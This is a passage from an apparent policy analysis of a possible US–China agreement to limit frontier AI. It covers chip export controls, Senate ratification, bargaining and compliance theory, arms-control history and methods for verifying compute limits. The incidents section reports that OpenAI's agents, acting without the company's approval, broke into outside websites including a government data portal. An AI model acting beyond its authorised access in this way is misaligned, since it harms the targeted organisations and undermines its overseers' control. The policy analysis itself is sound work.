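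Trump has also dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. If he believes that, he would see little to gain from a pause, even if inspectors could verify it well. In November, though, he cited his concern that AI "may be too super" as the reason for the joint guardrails. It is hard to tell how much weight to give either remark.

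### Chinese objections

Chinese leaders often speak in favour of controlling AI, but they object to controls aimed at China. In Lima, Xi complained about "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict export controls on a few sensitive technologies.

In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, written after the September summit, Li (李) describes AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side speeds up as calls to slow down grow louder. Li argues that responsible states should not use core technology as a bargaining chip or stretch the idea of national security to block the AI supply chain. Li directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security, so the article is probably close to official thinking, though it is not official policy.

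For someone who holds this view, an American proposal to limit AI can look like another export control. China has fewer advanced chips and would be giving up its chance to catch up. Inspectors counting those chips might also find some that were smuggled in against American law, which gives China another reason to keep its data centres closed. A treaty might have to protect anyone who declared smuggled chips from punishment.

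Li raises the possibility that the two countries could jointly control the pace of AI development, which goes beyond anything in the official texts. The article's more modest, practical proposals are a system for the two countries to warn each other of risks and incidents, and red lines for highly dangerous behaviour.

### Could Washington trade chips for safety?

In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, an AI chip less powerful than its best. In July it lifted the ban in return for 15% of the sales. Chinese regulators then asked Nvidia whether the H20 had security backdoors and discouraged companies from buying it. By October, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% in 2022 to almost nothing. Newsmax's *Trump Did Not Discuss Nvidia's Blackwell Chip With Xi* (2025)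 gives this history.

By November 2026 China could buy a better Nvidia chip, the H200, under licence, but Bessent said China was ordering few. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese customers had been able to rent computing power they could not buy.

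Offering chips could in principle help persuade states to comply with a safety agreement. In the worked example in the previous section, a state that saw only a 5% risk of catastrophe stood to gain 0.13 by racing while its rival paused. Suppose that state received chips worth v to it, and would lose that benefit if inspectors caught it cheating, which they would do with probability q. It would then do better to comply if qv exceeded 0.13. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the chips would have to be worth more than 0.26. The MIRI draft offers its members a similar bargain.

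The offer may not be worth enough to China. If China is already turning down the H200, it would presumably want the newest chips, but Trump said after Shenzhen that he would sell it only "older chips". His cabinet has been divided, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour of sales and Bessent more wary. Democrats have warned against looser controls. Rewarding a promise to restrain AI with the chips needed to build it is also risky. Sending the chips only to inspected sites would reduce that risk, but Chinese officials who suspected a backdoor in the H20 might not welcome American inspectors.

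Linking the two subjects could also delay simpler measures. Officials could agree to warn each other about a runaway AI system without settling who may buy which chips. If each side makes the warning system depend on getting its way over chips, it may get neither the warning system nor the chip policy it wants.

But a serious limit on AI development can hardly exclude chips, because most proposals would limit compute. American leverage may also shrink as Chinese chipmakers improve. Bessent thinks they are probably many years behind, while Trump has warned that China will make its own chips if the United States refuses to sell. If Trump is right, the United States has more to gain by using its leverage soon than later.

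### Bargaining with the Senate

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with the foreign government, and each must also win approval from those at home who can block the deal. Putnam called the agreements that could win this approval a country's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

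Suppose China would accept up to eight surprise inspections of its data centres a year, and the American president would insist on at least five. If only the president's approval were needed, any number from five to eight would work. If the treaty also needs a simple majority in the Senate, and the last senator needed for that majority insists on at least seven, only seven or eight would work. If it needs two thirds of the Senate, and the last senator needed insists on at least ten, no deal is possible.

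A smaller win-set can also help a negotiator. In the same example, under a simple majority, the American side could insist on seven inspections by truthfully telling Beijing that five would never pass. Xi would find this argument harder to use, because few people expect the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to reject a treaty that he wants. He still has to consider domestic interests, including chip makers such as Huawei, which gain customers when American chips are unavailable.

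If all 100 senators vote, 34 of them can defeat a treaty. In 1996, Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, 19 votes short of the two thirds it needed. Opponents argued that monitors might miss small tests and that the United States might someday need to test its ageing warheads. Opponents of a limit on AI make similar arguments about verification and the need for further research.

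The vote reflected more than senators' views of the treaty. Republican leaders had left the treaty waiting for two years, then scheduled the vote at less than two weeks' notice, and Clinton failed to get it postponed. The Senate can approve treaties with a rival, as it did in 2010 when it backed New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26. An AI treaty would need similar support from both parties, whichever controlled the Senate.

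Companies can't vote on a treaty, but they can lobby senators, and they would have to carry out its terms. Huang pressed the Trump administration to loosen export controls because Nvidia wanted Chinese revenue to fund its research. A company that trains models has less to gain than Nvidia from chip sales to China and more to lose from a limit on training. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, rival firms can do better by slowing down together, so some might accept a limit that also bound their Chinese competitors. Several AI executives have called for a slower pace.

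The US administration has so far asked companies for voluntary measures. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those auditors might one day help check compliance with an international agreement, but none of the published commitments limits the size of the models companies may train.

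### Agreements without a two-thirds vote

A president can avoid the two-thirds requirement in two main ways. One is to ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 with the interim SALT agreement, which froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. The other is to make an agreement on the president's own authority. John F. Kennedy's government set up the Moscow hotline this way in 1963, through a memorandum that took effect as soon as both sides signed it.

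An incident channel with China could have the same legal form as the hotline. A limit on AI development would be more difficult. American law bars the government from agreeing to limit the country's armed forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether a general-purpose AI model counts as an armament, though a president who had called AI decisive for national security would find it awkward to argue that it does not.

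The president would also need legal power over the companies. Existing law lets the Commerce Department control chip exports, but capping training runs inside the United States would probably require new legislation. Without it, the United States could agree to a limit but be unable to enforce it on American developers, so China would have good reason to ask for the legislation first.

Executive agreements are also easier to abandon than treaties. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote. Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, but a limit meant to last a decade would look more credible to Beijing if both American parties had voted for it.

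### Starting with incidents

Supporters of the incident channel argue it would prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, acting without the company's approval, broke into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A working channel would let one government warn the other before it retaliated.

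Sharing incident reports might also narrow the disagreements about risk that can keep one state from pausing. If officials regularly told each other about systems that had escaped their controls, they would at least share some evidence. Neither side would have to give up chips or models, and they could begin without much trust in each other.

Critics of this approach worry that the channel will replace limits, because two presidents can announce it as progress on AI safety and then face less pressure to do anything harder. It could even make racing more attractive, because reducing the chance that an accident starts a war weakens one reason to slow down. These concerns don't justify leaving two nuclear powers without a hotline, but they do mean that a working channel would not necessarily bring a treaty closer.

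The record so far gives the critics some support. No second round followed the Geneva talks, and the United States tightened chip controls the same week Trump and Xi discussed guardrails.

The September announcements left out important details. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The announcements also did not say whether either side must report an incident, or how soon. If each government can decide when to call, it will probably report another country's escaped model more readily than its own.

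## Does stronger enforcement make states less willing to sign?

The United States and China could agree on a channel for AI incidents without deciding what should happen to a government that failed to use it. They could hardly do the same with a limit on training, because a state that holds back its own AI programme wants to know that its rival would be penalised for cheating, and may refuse to sign without that assurance. But it would face the same penalties, and strong enforcement would hold it for years to any poor terms it accepted. That gives it a reason to fight over the terms or stay out.

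### Why a durable deal can take longer to reach

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over many possible agreements, which they rank differently, and then enforce the one they chose. Political scientists had mostly studied enforcement, and had concluded that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each then has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon accepts this, but argues that the same expectation also makes states bargain harder.

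Suppose a state's payoff is 1 a year without a deal, 2 under a deal that favours its rival, and 4 under a deal in its own favour. If it holds out for a year instead of signing the worse deal today, it loses 1, but if its rival then gives in, it gains an extra 2 in every later year. The present value of that gain is 2δ/(1 − δ), where the discount factor δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. The gain is worth 2 if δ is 0.5 and 18 if δ is 0.9.

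If δ, the weight the state gives next year's gains relative to this year's, is 0.5, the state should hold out for that year only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to give in. If δ is 0.9, a 6% chance is enough. The rival can make the same calculation, so both may hold out and end up with no deal, even though each would prefer a deal to none. Better enforcement raises δ because it makes the deal more likely to survive long enough to produce later gains.

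In Fearon's full model, neither state knows when the other will give in. He gives an example in which the worse deal is worth 5 a year more to each state than no deal, the better one is worth 6 more, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. At a discount rate of 2%, his formula gives an average wait of five years. The wait is also five years at the original 10% if the worse deal is worth only 1 a year more than no deal and the better one 2 more. Governments that thought an AI race would be very harmful to them would therefore have less reason to hold out.

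The model's limit of two possible deals matters a lot, because standard bargaining models predict that states agree at once if they can offer any compromise and know exactly what the other wants. Some models still predict delay when each state is unsure how long the other can bear to wait, because holding out is a way to look tough. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer in this case.

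Weak enforcement would not necessarily produce an AI agreement faster. If states expect a deal to collapse, they have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. Fearon expects such states to discuss how monitoring might work, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. The American and Chinese statements on AI look rather like what Fearon predicts.

Fearon finds some support for his argument in the Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and the Americans used arms talks largely for propaganda. Once satellites could observe missile sites, the two sides negotiated seriously, and argued mainly about which missiles to count and how many each could keep. But monitoring was not the only obstacle in the 1950s. In June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United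 States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. An American official who expects export controls to keep China behind could make the same argument today.

### Do states comply because treaties ask little?

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) doubt that punishment does much to make treaties work. They consider sanctions costly, difficult to organise and of doubtful effect. They assume instead that states generally keep their agreements. Governments negotiate terms that suit them, and officials then follow the rules routinely, so anyone who proposes an outright violation struggles to persuade the rest. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this assumption or the opposite one, that states keep their word only when it benefits them.

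On this view, most breaches are not deliberate. They happen because an agreement's wording is unclear, a state lacks the means to comply, or social and economic conditions change. The remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that compliance is high but argue that states may comply without enforcement because they choose treaties that require little change. A school orchestra that rarely rehearses may likewise make few mistakes because it plays easy pieces. The interim SALT agreement of 1972 required little because the United States was building no launchers for intercontinental missiles at the time and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the total number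 of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

Downs and colleagues use a model of a tariff treaty to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can gain for a time by breaking a promise to lower them. As the promised cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. For a cut of 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop both countries from cheating. But even if each threatens to retaliate forever, they can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. If the only penalty for breaking an AI agreement is that the other side starts racing too, there may be a similar limit on how much restraint the agreement can require.

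World trade rules developed roughly as this argument predicts. Under the old system, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to open their markets further in the Uruguay Round of the 1980s and 1990s, they reversed the procedure, so that retaliation now goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it. The MIRI draft is closer to the old system, because the United States and China could each veto a penalty against itself, but it would require much more restraint than a tariff cut does.

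Treaties on intermediate-range missiles (1987) and strategic arms (1991) are exceptions, because they required deep cuts without special provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suggest that these treaties may have been less deep than they look, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept the weapons was disappearing. That explanation fits the 1991 treaty better than the 1987 one, which the two governments signed while the Soviet Union was still intact.

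Rules on oil pollution from tankers give more direct evidence. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were between three and thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, governments adopted a rule that required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator some $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine, and compliance became almost perfect. Stronger enforcement doesn't fully explain the improvement, because a missing tank is also much easier to detect than a discharge at sea.

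The tanker rule worked without requiring one government to punish another. An AI treaty could use the same method against companies, for example by having member states refuse to sell them chips or buy their services. This would do little against a secret state project that already had chips.

Chayes and Chayes are probably right that unclear rules and lack of control would cause many breaches of an AI treaty. The United States and China don't yet use the same name for the technology. The intrusions by OpenAI's agents suggest that a government could easily be responsible for a breach that nobody ordered. A treaty that punished every breach automatically might turn an accident into a confrontation.

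Chayes and Chayes think that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" overall level of compliance. This is reasonable for pollution, where one violator usually does limited damage. The standard is harder to apply to AI, because one secret project might give its owner a decisive lead even if every other project followed the rules.

Even perfect compliance may not achieve a treaty's purpose. As Chayes and Chayes note, members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas while the whale population collapsed, because the quotas were too high. States could likewise respect a fixed limit on training compute while better algorithms made the limit useless.

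### Do tougher treaties have fewer members?

Many scholars believe that treaties that demand more of states attract fewer members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this by comparing how many states had ratified each of more than 200 global environmental treaties with different provisions. They expected specific obligations, monitoring and enforcement to deter states, and expected financial or technical help and procedures for settling disputes to attract them.

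Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties with more specific obligations had fewer ratifications, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no statistically significant effect. Provisions to help members substantially increased participation, and dispute settlement provisions also tended to increase it. The researchers conclude that governments don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more states to join.

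This is only moderately encouraging for AI. The study covers treaties that governments negotiated successfully, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never get that far. If states reject strong enforcement during the talks, there is no treaty to count. Counting ratifications also gives every state the same weight, but an AI treaty with 150 members would achieve little if China or the United States were missing.

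Downs and colleagues suggest that states wanting a deep agreement might do better to start with a small group. For AI, starting small could gain time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would give the United States about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they would have perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. A deep agreement between the two could therefore be worth having, but it would not last unless other states joined or the two suppressed AI projects elsewhere.

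A treaty can also set different obligations for different members. Bernauer and colleagues cite a model by Michael Gilligan in which the trade-off between depth and participation arises only if every member must adopt the same policy. An AI treaty could require intrusive inspections in the United States and China but ask a state with no large data centres only to report its chip imports. That state would then have little reason to object to the stricter terms for the others.

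A treaty can be ratified and still fail to achieve its aims. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 that used stronger methods. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects that governments intended, but most others did not. Among the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties in the other fields more effective.

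That finding supports Downs and colleagues but does not prove that adding penalties to a weak treaty would make it work. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to comply with. Trade treaties also have an advantage that an AI limit would lack, because exporters lose money when another country breaks the rules and so press their own government to respond.

### Hard and soft law

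Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explain in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) why states often prefer agreements with weak enforcement. In their terms, law is hard when its obligations are binding and precise and when states let an outside body interpret and apply them. It becomes softer as any of these features weakens. Hard law makes promises more credible, which is most useful where cheating is tempting and difficult to detect. But it takes more effort to negotiate and reduces a state's control over its own affairs, which governments especially dislike in matters of security. Soft law also lets states learn how a rule works before they commit further.

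States could be strongly tempted to cheat on an AI limit, which calls for hard law. But governments also see AI as vital to their security and don't know what a limit would make them give up in five years, which favours soft law. Abbott and Snidal's argument would support starting with softer commitments if states had time to learn from them, but it is weaker if AI could become dangerous before they finished learning.

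Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders also avoid strong penalties because they expect to sometimes want to break the rules themselves. In trade, they may want to protect an industry during a recession, so they prefer penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to permit an occasional breach. A president might similarly want the freedom to build a larger AI model than an agreement allows if a future crisis seemed to require it.

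The Council of Europe's AI convention is legally binding but weak in most other respects. The negotiators disagreed about whether it should cover private companies as well as public bodies, and settled on letting each party either apply the convention's obligations to companies or address the risks in some other appropriate way. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Parties must report on what they have done, but the convention contains no sanctions for those that do too little.

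The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. No signatory had ratified it by September 2025. The exceptions may have made signing easier, but they did not lead to quick ratification. The same exceptions would defeat the purpose of a treaty limiting frontier AI, because private companies build most of the leading models and governments could claim that almost any model mattered to national security.

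### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed much harder law for atomic energy. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American study, had recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. A state that wanted a bomb would have to seize them, which would warn everybody else. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June, added punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

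The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto because it expected the Americans and their allies to outvote it. It also objected to the timetable, under which the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up only after the system of control was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty that would first ban the weapons and require their destruction within three months.

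The American timetable required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its chance of a bomb while the United States still had several. The Soviet timetable required the United States to give up its bombs before it could be sure that nobody else was building any. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not pass the Security Council without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

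Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original study, later wrote that the punishment clause added nothing to the plan and was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance. Punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war, whatever the voting rules were. Still, a softer clause probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin already had a bomb project and may not have been willing to stop it on any terms.

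Negotiators on AI would face a similar problem of timing. If China opened its data centres to inspectors first, it would reveal how far behind it was and where its chips were, while American companies continued to advance. If the United States stopped development first, China could catch up before inspections began. The two countries could instead move in small, matched steps, so that neither would lose much if the other backed out halfway. This would take longer, however, and some steps are hard to match because inspectors would still know what they had seen even if a government closed its data centres to them again.

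### What could punish a great power?

The Security Council would be little help in enforcing a treaty against the United States or China, because either can veto sanctions. A treaty could set up its own body and deny the accused state a vote, but great powers can obstruct such bodies too. The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. A country that loses a trade dispute can now file an appeal that cannot be decided, and so avoid the retaliation that the rules were meant to make automatic.

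States can also impose sanctions without an international body's permission. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and restricted its trade. Russia suffered economic losses but continued the war, partly because China and India kept buying its oil. An American or Chinese leader who thought AI would decide the country's future might accept similar losses.

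Scher and colleagues' agreement would use export controls on chips, economic sanctions and visa bans to pressure states. These could be powerful against a small country that imports all its chips. They are less useful against China, because the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips, and China cannot avoid a penalty already in force by complying. Washington would have to relax the controls before it could threaten China with them again.

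China can also hurt the United States. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons manufacturers need, then suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce. The threat of such controls might help deter the United States from breaching an agreement, but it would weaken as the United States found other suppliers.

The simplest penalty is to stop complying in return. The Vienna Convention allows one party to a two-party treaty to suspend or end it if the other commits a serious breach. The United States did something like this with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, and after years of complaints and some sanctions, it left the treaty in 2019. Russia kept the missile, though it lost whatever protection the treaty had given it.

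Fearon's model can show when the threat to resume racing would be enough. Suppose that each state gets 0.5 a year from a deal, loses 1 a year in a race, and discounts the future by 10% a year. A state that cheats gets an amount a per year until the other side notices and responds. After that, both race forever. Complying is better if the delay before the response is no longer than

10 × ln((a + 1)/(a − 0.5)) years.

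If a is 2, the other side has almost seven years to respond. If a is 10, it has about 18 months, and if a is 50, less than four months. Fairer terms give the other side more time. If a is 10, a state that got only 0.1 a year from the deal would cheat unless it expected a response within about 13 months.

These figures hold only if retaliation still works when it comes, which may not be true for a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that one could give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined even nuclear deterrence, so any response would have to come before the project was finished. The response window is the time in which rivals could still counter a secret advance. If that window lasted six months, sanctions that take years to work would be useless.

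Sabotage or a military strike could be fast enough to stop a state that broke the agreement, but either might start a war between nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman think a state might still attack if it believed it could keep the fighting limited and considered a rival's superintelligence worse than that fighting. A government that had broken the agreement might bet that its rival wouldn't attack, particularly if the evidence of cheating was uncertain.

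The parties could reduce that danger by agreeing beforehand on smaller responses to lesser breaches. If one side refused an inspection, for example, the other could suspend its own inspections and start preparing to resume training. But the threat would be stronger coming from the state that could resume faster. If the United States had more chips and better models when the agreement broke down, China would have more to fear from a renewed race, and its own threat to resume training would do less to deter the United States.

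## What would verification cost, and would states pay it?

Penalties deter cheating only if a state thinks its rival would notice. Verification requires money for inspectors and equipment, and it also lets a rival see things a government would rather hide. Fear of exposure has probably prevented more arms control agreements than the expense has.

### When openness is dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit arms because inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting. Two rivals could in principle agree to keep the same balance of power without paying for an arms race. The usual explanation for why they rarely do is fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, since a state could prove its honesty by letting in enough inspectors.

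In their model, one state could arm in secret and a rival wants to monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather use what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

Suppose that in each period a secret programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G more to the cheat than punishment would be. The agreement offers a reward S for complying, which the cheat loses if the programme succeeds or if monitors notice it first. If monitors notice an unfinished programme with probability τ, then, ignoring discounting, the state complies when

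(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

When S is 4, G is 20 and k is 1, monitors need to notice the programme only 17% of the time if it has a 10% chance of success in each period, but 69% of the time if it has a 20% chance. A weapon that a state could build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring. If inspections that close would also show the rival how to win a war, the two states cannot make a deal.

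Coe and Vaynman's best evidence is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the visits it obstructed were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the security service that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to go there, because that service had hidden the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA reportedly used inspections to contact people plotting against him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

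Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor the limits without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors inside them. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have seen how small its stocks of war material were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

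Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented. Other scholars blame domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are an obstacle mainly because they demand inspections that the other side cannot safely accept.

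A complete register of AI data centres would also be a list of targets, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to consider bombing such sites. Inspectors close to the machines might also help their own government steal a model. But private companies own most of the large American data centres, and satellite photographs already show many of them, so inspections would probably reveal less than they would at a missile factory. China is more secretive and has more to lose by opening up. In either country, the risks would be greater if the armed forces used the same buildings.

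### Inspections in three treaties

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily lose track of, so the treaty needed inspectors. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union expected the Americans to use such inspections to study its permitted weapons. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories with secrets such as stealth technology.

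The final treaty gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections at listed sites, and let it keep inspectors permanently outside one missile plant in the other country. At the Soviet plant, in Votkinsk, the Americans could scan departing missiles for banned types without learning the technical details of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also came to see inspections as less dangerous, concluding that the armed forces opposed them mostly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. The scanner helped, but it might have made little difference a few years earlier, before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

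The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, goes further on paper by letting a member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The host cannot simply refuse, but it can cover equipment, put away documents and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter. It also has up to 108 hours after they reach the country to let them into the site. These protections made the convention easier to accept for states with unrelated secrets, and 193 states have joined. Even so, the US law that carries out the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

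As of 2025, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection. Britain did not request one even after accusing Russia of the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. States have probably held back partly because an inspection that found nothing would seem to clear the accused. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but states may have accepted it partly because they did not expect anyone to use it often. Routine inspections have achieved much more. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared.

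The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not provide for inspections. In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had broken it by running a large secret programme, and from 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would do little to detect cheating but would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks.

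In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Washington thought the protocol would reveal too little about cheating and too much about other activities. Many American allies disagreed and wanted to go ahead. Fear of exposure was not the only obstacle, since the Bush administration was sceptical of arms control in general and some developing countries were holding out for looser export controls.

Verifying a limit on very large training runs is currently more like verifying the missile treaty than the biological one, because these runs need many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Biological laboratories are small and numerous, and nearly all of them do legitimate work. As better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model requires, verifying the limit will become more like verifying the biological treaty.

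### What inspectors could check now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long different verification methods would take to prepare, assuming strong political support. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Governments could set up a register of each chip's owner and location in less than a year. Most of the other methods need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The methods that are ready soonest therefore tend to expose a state most.

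Counting chips shows where they are but not how they are being used. One way to check their use relies on the fact that training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' written questions requires much less communication. A treaty could require companies to divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any code. But the slow connections might also prevent permitted uses that move a lot of data, such as generating video.

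Another method is to repeat part of a company's declared work in a data centre that both countries trust, and see whether the results match. This gives stronger evidence, but the company would have to supply its code and data. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government might by then consider them as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of check. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips to record either the data passing between chips or physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Each could in principle verify compliance without the others, so a state would not have to rely on a single method. Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people need little preparation,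 although they work only if somebody who knows about a violation reveals it. The technical methods still need substantial research, and the working paper's summary gives no dates for it.

The table combines the two papers' judgements about readiness with what each method would require of the inspected state.

| Method | Readiness | What the state has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras at declared sites | Available immediately | Foreign inspectors in its data centres |
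| Whistleblowing and interviews | Little preparation needed | Staff talking to foreigners |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Inspection of equipment and loss of some permitted uses |
| Repeating declared work | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Use of its code and data there |
| Secure processor beside each chip | One to two years to develop, about one more to make and fit | Temporary access to its chips |
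| Security built into new AI chips | Three to five years | Outside control over part of the chip's design |

These estimates, which Scher and Thiergart made in November 2024, are for how long the work would take, not when it would be finished. Plan A's monitoring equipment still did not exist in 2026.

A state also has to worry about chips its rival has not declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources, located sites holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could name the owning company for 15.7 million of the chips. It looked only for large sites, and governments would also have declarations and spies. But Plan A relies on finding 98.5% of existing chips, and on Epoch's count the other 1.5% would be about 300,000.

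Koopmanschap and Barten think states could monitor declared sites and track new chips even under a low compute limit. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the limit falls, because small sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. David Sacks's claim that nobody could verify Chinese compliance therefore looks too strong for declared sites, but more plausible for hidden ones. Their paper considers only whether verification is technically possible, not whether governments would allow it.

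Some treaties would need more intrusive checks. The MIRI draft, for example, would ban some research that can be done on an ordinary laptop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, including automated code reviews and sting operations. It also notes that who does the checking affects both the security risk and whether governments would find the checks politically acceptable. An American company might let a foreign inspector count its chips but not read its researchers' code.

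A treaty that required AI systems to be safe would also be difficult to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards. No test can yet show, to the satisfaction of experts everywhere, whether an AI system will cause harm. Negotiators may therefore prefer to limit chips and training runs, even if they care more about how the finished systems behave.

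### Detecting a breach or preventing it

So far, verification has meant detecting breaches and leaving governments to respond. Hardware could instead block forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, inside a case designed to disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could report whether the chip had followed the rules or block work that broke them.

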